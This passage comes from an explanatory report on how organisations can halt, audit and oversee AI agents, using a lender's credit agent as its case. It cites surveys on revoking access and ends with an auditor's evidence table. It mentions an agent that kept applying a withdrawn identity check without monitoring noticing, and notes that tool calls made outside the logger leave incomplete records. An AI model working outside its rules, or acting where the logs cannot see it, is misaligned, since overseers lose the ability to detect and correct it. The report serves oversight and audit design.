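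After a halt, officers have to find every customer whose application is unfinished, and the case identifier would help them do so. In Guda and colleagues' published algorithms, the software writes one record before a tool runs and another when the tool finishes. If a case has the first record but not the second, something interrupted the call. After each drill, the lender could search for such cases and compare them with the list its officers drew up by hand.

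If a script calls a tool directly, bypassing the software that writes the log, a record of this kind can omit the call and still look complete. Guda and colleagues call this the dominant practical failure. It is a good reason to use the receiving systems' own records to count actions taken after the halt order.

Internal auditors also discovered that the agent was applying an identity check that the compliance team had withdrawn for some applicants. The monitoring software had not caught this. The fault was less harmful than a bad loan, but it shows how long an agent can do the wrong thing in an orderly way without setting off an alarm.

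These findings come from one deployment, described by people who worked on it. They don't name the institution, its records are confidential, and their published code isn't the production system and runs on invented data. Outsiders therefore can't check the findings, and one case can't show how common the faults are. The findings also concern permissions and records, so they don't show how quickly anyone could have stopped the agents. The share of automated cases suggests that a halt would be difficult for human reviewers, because if they normally review one case in five, it would send them about five times as many.

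### How many organisations could pass?

Surveys give some indication, but they record what people say about their employers, not the results of drills. The most relevant is by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. In October 2026, the research firm Opinion Matters surveyed 900 senior technology leaders for Gravitee, 600 in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 6 percent can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, 17 percent give each agent its own identity, and fewer than one in ten organisations have a named person formally accountable for what their agents do.

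The announcement doesn't give the wording of the questions, so it is unclear whether the hour starts at the first sign of trouble or when somebody gives the order, and whether revoking access means revoking it everywhere. The start time can decide whether an organisation meets the limit. In the lender's drill, the stages after the decision took eight minutes, but somebody who needed six hours to notice the fault would miss a one-hour limit that started with the first bad loan.

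In the same survey, 58 percent of respondents had already revoked an agent's access during a live incident. Even if that group includes everyone who says they can revoke access within an hour, at least 52 percent of all respondents have had to revoke access but don't claim they can do it that quickly. Only one in eight can fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days ago, so most would also struggle to give an auditor the records from last month's drill.

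The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), which the security company Aembit commissioned. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 28 percent said their organisation holds security or IT responsible when an agent does something unintended, 25 percent said development or engineering, and 18 percent said the business or product owner. Another 15 percent were unsure. The lender's arrangement, in which the head of lending answers for the agent, therefore seems fairly unusual.

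Ownership is also patchy within organisations. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey for Zenity, only 15 percent of organisations said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer was between 26 and 50 percent, which leaves at least half of an organisation's agents without one.

These figures don't always measure the same thing. In the Aembit survey, 36 percent said they give an agent its own dedicated identity, about twice Gravitee's 17 percent. But Aembit's respondents could choose several arrangements, so the 36 percent can include organisations that do this for only some of their agents. Gravitee counted those that do it for every agent.

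An organisation can't test the halt on an agent it doesn't know about. In a survey for Token Security, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82 percent of organisations had unknown agents running in their systems, and only 21 percent had a formal process for retiring agents. The survey covered 418 IT and security professionals (The Paypers, *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for which Strata commissioned a survey of 285 people, reports that 21 percent keep a real-time list of their agents and another 32 percent have a list that isn't updated in real time.

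Organisations also differ in how they stop an agent. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 49 percent of those in the Aembit survey disable identities or revoke tokens, while 42 percent shut down the computing environment where the agent runs. The lender's order of operations requires both. Based on these two figures alone, anywhere from zero to 42 percent of the organisations could be doing both.

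In the Zenity survey, 58 percent of organisations take five hours or longer to detect and respond to an incident. Akeyless, which sells identity security, surveyed 400 IT and security leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom. Its *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026) puts the average time to detect a compromised agent at 14 hours. An agent that makes two calls a minute could make 1,680 in that time. Containing the agent and repairing the damage together take nearly another week, so the figure doesn't show when the agent stopped.

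Every sponsor here sells a remedy for the problem its survey found, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution. Some respondents who say they can revoke access within an hour have probably never tried, and others might manage it even though they don't claim to. Nobody has measured how many organisations could pass a drill today, but the proportion is probably small, because revoking access is only part of what a drill checks.

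### What an auditor could inspect

The lender can organise its evidence around what the AI Act expects of an overseer and a deployer, and take some of the arrangements from existing guidance. AWS advises its customers to have an emergency process that can return a system to a stable version, disable functions or switch to a safe mode, and to document how to shut down any high-risk system. *Beyond Human Identity* (Mukhija and Gupta, 2026) recommends giving each agent a registry entry that lists its business owner, application owner, purpose, tools, permitted data and lifecycle stage, and disabling any agent that nobody claims.

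An auditor should choose some of the samples herself. If the lender picks the night, the officer and the credential for her to test, it will probably pick ones that work. Tsipursky recommends an outside evaluator, who can verify that access ends even when a service provider reports that everything is healthy. For the lending agent, the evidence could look like this:

| Requirement | Organisational arrangement | Technical arrangement | Evidence an auditor could inspect |
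|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned person | Five named and trained credit officers share a rota, and the head of lending answers for the agent | A registry entry with the agent's owner, purpose and tools | Training records, last month's rota, and an unannounced call to tonight's officer |
| Authority | Any officer may halt the agent without approval, and nobody blames her for a false alarm | Access rights that match the written permission | A list of rights from the directory, and an officer logging in to the stop control while the auditor watches |
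| Override | Officers may reverse any single decision | A hold on payments, and a way to take one application away from the agent | Reversed decisions, traced by case identifier, with the time each took |
| Halt | A written order of steps, with a named person and a deputy for each | A gateway block, process shutdown and revocation, all outside the agent's control | Results of surprise drills: time to halt, share of access cut, and actions after the order |
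| Safe state | Officers who can take over unfinished loans, with a deadline for each kind of work | A list of open tasks, and a unique reference for each payment | Urgent loans completed on time with the agent off, and a restart with no duplicate payments |
| Continued monitoring | An officer on call at all hours, and a new drill after each significant change | Alerts, and logs that the agent can't alter | Time from a planted fault to the first alert, and dates of repairs after failed drills |
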